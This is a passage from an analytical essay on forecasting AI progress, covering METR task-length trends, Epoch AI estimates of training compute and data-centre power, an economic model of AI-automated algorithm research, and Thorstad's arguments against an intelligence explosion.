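Reasoning models provide one test of whether a rate can be predicted without knowing the discoveries behind it. Starting from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and assuming a doubling every 196 days, a forecaster who knew nothing about reasoning models would have predicted 78 minutes for August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.7 and would have reached 214 minutes about nine months late. That is fairly good for a 60-fold rise, but the test makes the method look better than it is, because METR calculated the 196 days partly from models released after 2023.

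Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the length of tasks AI can complete rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, after reasoning models arrived. They attribute the advances of that period mainly to better methods rather than larger training runs. Extrapolation would have correctly predicted that the length would keep growing, but reasoning models probably made it grow faster than the earlier trend implied. A rate of growth is easiest to forecast when it comes from many small discoveries, because no single one can change it much.

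Extrapolation is also more reliable if the people making the discoveries stay much the same, but AI may already be changing who makes them. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

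## Training compute and the automation of AI research

AI has progressed partly through better methods and partly because companies have increased training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. This trend might seem easier to project than the discovery of better methods, because it depends on chips and power stations, which we can count.

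### Chips, money and power

The table puts Epoch AI's estimates beside two from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large computer clusters.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
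| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Performance of leading supercomputers (2025 study) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power needs of leading supercomputers (2025 study) | 2× | 12 months |

Training compute has grown faster than the computing power of the hardware used for training, partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It rarely makes sense to train for more than about nine months, because a company that started later, with better chips and methods, could end up with a better model. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. After five years at that rate, it would be less than a fifth of what it would have been on the old trend.

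Leading companies have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do forever. A company that uses 10% of the world's AI chips and doubles its share every year will have 80% after three years, and then it can't double its share again. From then on, its computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Growth in the computing power of new chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

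Speeding up production again would cost a great deal. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year, it would pass the current output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in about seven years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a case study of Anthropic which concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate problem, but also an estimate from June that five of the biggest builders would soon be spending more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in.

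Electricity supply limits how large AI data centres can grow. In September 2026 the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, could supply its computers with about 946 megawatts. The world generates roughly 3.6 million megawatts of electricity on average, about 3,800 times as much. If the power of the largest site doubled every year, it would pass the world's current average in 2038. At the recent pace of doubling every ten months, it would do so in 2036.

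Growth in power use must slow before one building uses all the world's electricity, though we couldn't infer this from the exponential curve alone. This limit is loose because growth could slow much earlier, the world could generate more electricity, and chips could do more with each watt. The computing power of the largest site has been growing about 1.4 times as fast each year as its power capacity, so training compute could keep growing for a while after power capacity stopped growing.

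Construction data help much more with forecasts of the next two years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images and permits to estimate what companies are building. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has overtaken Colossus 2 and now has about 1,037 megawatts. The largest planned site listed, in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months would require about 3,600 megawatts by then.

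The known plans fall well short of the trend. Epoch AI doesn't track every site, and one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company that wants to exceed the Wisconsin site by mid-2028 must have started already. For that period, we can learn more from photographs of building sites than from the trend. Nobody has started building the sites of 2034, so for those we have only the trend and some distant limits.

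### When AI supplies the research effort

Companies could also get more from the same chips by finding better algorithms. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists examine what happens when AI helps to find them. They start from a standard model of invention by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of algorithms, which doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability, and let *R* be research effort. Then

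d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *R*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to improve algorithms by a given percentage as they get better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

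Suppose companies increase research effort *R* at a steady rate *g* by hiring more people. The top of the fraction, *R*^λ, then grows at λ*g*. Algorithms settle into steady growth when the bottom, *A*^β, grows just as fast, which happens when *A* grows at (λ/β)*g*. If the hiring stops, *A*^β keeps rising while *R*^λ doesn't, and progress gradually slows.

If AI systems take over the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* varies as *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as algorithms improve if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is less than β. The table shows an example of each case, assuming that *A* takes 12 months to double just after AI takes over.

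| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth before AI takes over | 2*g* | 0.67*g* |
| First doubling afterwards | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 34 months |

If β is 0.5, all the doublings together take less than 41 months, so the formula has a finite-time singularity, like the 1960 population forecast. If β is 1.5, progress continues but keeps slowing.

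Before AI takes over AI research, the ratio λ/β equals the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows, and we can try to measure both. Afterwards, progress accelerates if this ratio is greater than one. If λ and β stay the same, we could therefore use data from before the transition to predict whether progress will accelerate after it.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year, like the number of staff and the supply of chips. The next table combines this growth rate with the estimates they list for how fast algorithms have improved. Some of these estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

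| Improvement in algorithms per year | λ/β | After AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | Slows |
| 2.5× (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | Slows |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.00 | Stays steady |
| 3.5× (all of training) | 1.14 | Accelerates |
| 10× (all of training) | 2.10 | Accelerates |

Reasonable estimates of the same history therefore give opposite predictions. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would give a ratio of 1.6 instead of one.

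### Why the ratio might change

Even a perfect measurement of the past ratio would help only if λ and β stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues assume that human and AI effort affect algorithms in the same way, so that they can use historical data about human researchers to predict what AI researchers will do. This is a large assumption, because a thousand copies of one model might all try the same idea, which would lower λ. They might also share results much faster than people do, which would raise it.

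There is little past evidence about this, because AI has only recently begun to do much of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots. Agents that could write whole files came in 2025. The main estimate behind the threefold improvement dates from 2024, so it describes research done almost entirely by people.

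Limited compute is a more definite problem. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Suppose research effort depends on both algorithms and experimental compute *E*, with AI doing the work that staff used to do:

*R* = *A*^0.4 *E*^0.6

If the supply of compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithms varies as *A*^(0.4λ−β). With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, whereas without the limit each took 29% less time. We could not have predicted this slowdown from the historical data, because as long as staff and compute grew at the same rate, research effort did too, and the measured ratio was two whether or not compute could limit research.

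Progress could still speed up a lot without becoming self-sustaining. If experimental compute keeps growing at the old rate *g* in this example, algorithms eventually improve at a rate of 6*g*, three times as fast as before AI took over the research. But their improvement would then depend on chip production, so halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the rate of improvement too. More capable AI could also strengthen the feedback by earning money to buy more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly.

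The effect of automating AI research depends heavily on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, a million more AI researchers would achieve nothing once all the available compute was in use. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this substitutability from past price changes was inconclusive. They suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to teams inside AI companies. This would be expensive, but it would separate the effects of labour and compute, which have always grown together.

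AI may also improve some algorithms and not others. Suppose training involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need no compute, the other still needs as much as before, so training efficiency can only double. An early acceleration might therefore be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which fades as the remaining step comes to use most of the compute.

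### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to judge whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. They assume λ/β is one, and estimate from past models how much a model's score rises when its algorithms improve. With these values, progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

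Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the staff probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

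This is a sensible first estimate, but different assumptions could easily reverse its conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% a point to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. That gain is also an average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be the same, but the recent gain would be 19% a point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

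Other evidence shows that AI companies use AI much more than they did, but this use is an input to research and doesn't show how much the AI helps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which a typical researcher's use rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This trend also has an obvious limit, since another year of monthly doublings would bring it to about $2.5 million a day per researcher.

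Measures of AI's effect on output differ. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the number of lines doesn't measure the quality of the code. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

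METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, which is more useful evidence because it concerns the models themselves. But in its first year, a one-time rise to a faster steady rate would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether the pace keeps rising while compute and staff grow no faster than before.

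An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at work that needs judgement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms could then improve faster and faster with little effect on the rest of the economy.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more capable than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) rejects the strong form of this idea, in which AI keeps improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve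 in this way, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. He says the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI would face it too.

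Thorstad is probably right, but this only shows that β is greater than zero. Progress can still accelerate if λ is greater than β, as one of his own examples illustrates. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and companies kept Moore's law going by increasing their research effort to match. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so λ/β was about five. If chips had done their own research, with effort in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

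Chips with twice as many transistors didn't do twice as much research. Thorstad similarly argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a better objection because it challenges the assumption that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. But research effort doesn't have to rise that fast for progress to accelerate. With a ratio of five, each doubling of capacity would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

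Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic: a lead of 400 points means a player's expected score is ten times their opponent's. A linear rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest measures of ability that grow exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which came out after his article, is a reasonable candidate.

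His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the rest can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Building factories and power stations takes time, so some parts of AI development will be hard to speed up. This is a good reason to doubt an explosion without limit, but research that went ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

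The philosopher David Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion using the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. He supports it by pointing out that Alan Turing could help design a computer and an average person couldn't, although he thinks their abilities differed relatively little. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the same relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

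This reply is convincing, and it also applies to the threshold of 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Crossing it would show that AI progress was feeding itself at that moment but, as they acknowledge, not that it would continue to do so. Thorstad therefore gives good reasons not to expect intelligence to grow by many orders of magnitude. He does much less to rule out a few years of unusually fast progress, and he says that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration.

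### Trends that people can change

Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* that the universe as a whole will become harder to predict. As technology improves, intentional action can affect more of the world, and what people can affect is usually less predictable than what they can't. Their main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers could predict its 1986 return with great confidence. Our instruments are better now, but Ćirković and Walker think we should be less confident about its return in 2061, because by then many countries and companies may be able to knock it off course.

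Hume doubted that we could justify any belief about whether the future will resemble the past. Ćirković and Walker go further and say we have positive reason to think it won't. They compare the universe to a pack of cards. If a dealer turns over the same unshuffled pack again and again, we can predict every card. Prediction gets harder if the dealer shuffles after each round, and harder still if the dealer shuffles after each card. They think our universe is moving slowly towards more shuffling.

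Control often makes things more predictable. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is easier to forecast than the temperature outside. We can say something about the largest data centre of 2028 only because people intend to build it and have applied for permits. What people control stays predictable as long as their goals don't change and they are able to achieve them.

People have always controlled training compute, yet it has followed a fairly steady curve since 2020 because several rich companies have wanted more of it. Opposition hasn't changed that curve much so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That total is less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in a year.

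A decision to pause would have a more direct effect. If all the leading companies stopped training for two weeks and then continued at the old rate, training compute would stay about 6% below the original curve. After a three-month pause it would be a third below, and if governments capped the size of training runs it would fall further behind every year. The data up to the day of the decision would be the same in each case, so Ćirković and Walker are right that we can't predict such decisions by extending the curve. But a short pause would hardly affect a ten-year forecast, so people's ability to change a trend doesn't always make it much less predictable.

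Economists have a more exact version of this worry. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, in data from the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have hoped to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once workers expect higher prices, they ask for higher wages, and employers no longer have a reason to hire more people. In the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

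Lucas thought economists should predict the effects of a new policy by modeling what people want and what constrains them, then working out how they would respond. If a government capped training runs, for example, companies might use their chips for more experiments or let finished models work longer on each problem. AI could then keep improving for some time after training compute stopped growing, and the old relation between training compute and AI progress would no longer hold.

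The same problem affects the evidence about algorithms. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. One explanation is that better algorithms are useful only with ever more training compute, in which case progress would stall if compute stopped growing. Another is that researchers looked for methods that suit very large training runs because they knew their companies were about to pay for them. In that case, researchers with a fixed supply of compute would look for different methods, and might find them.
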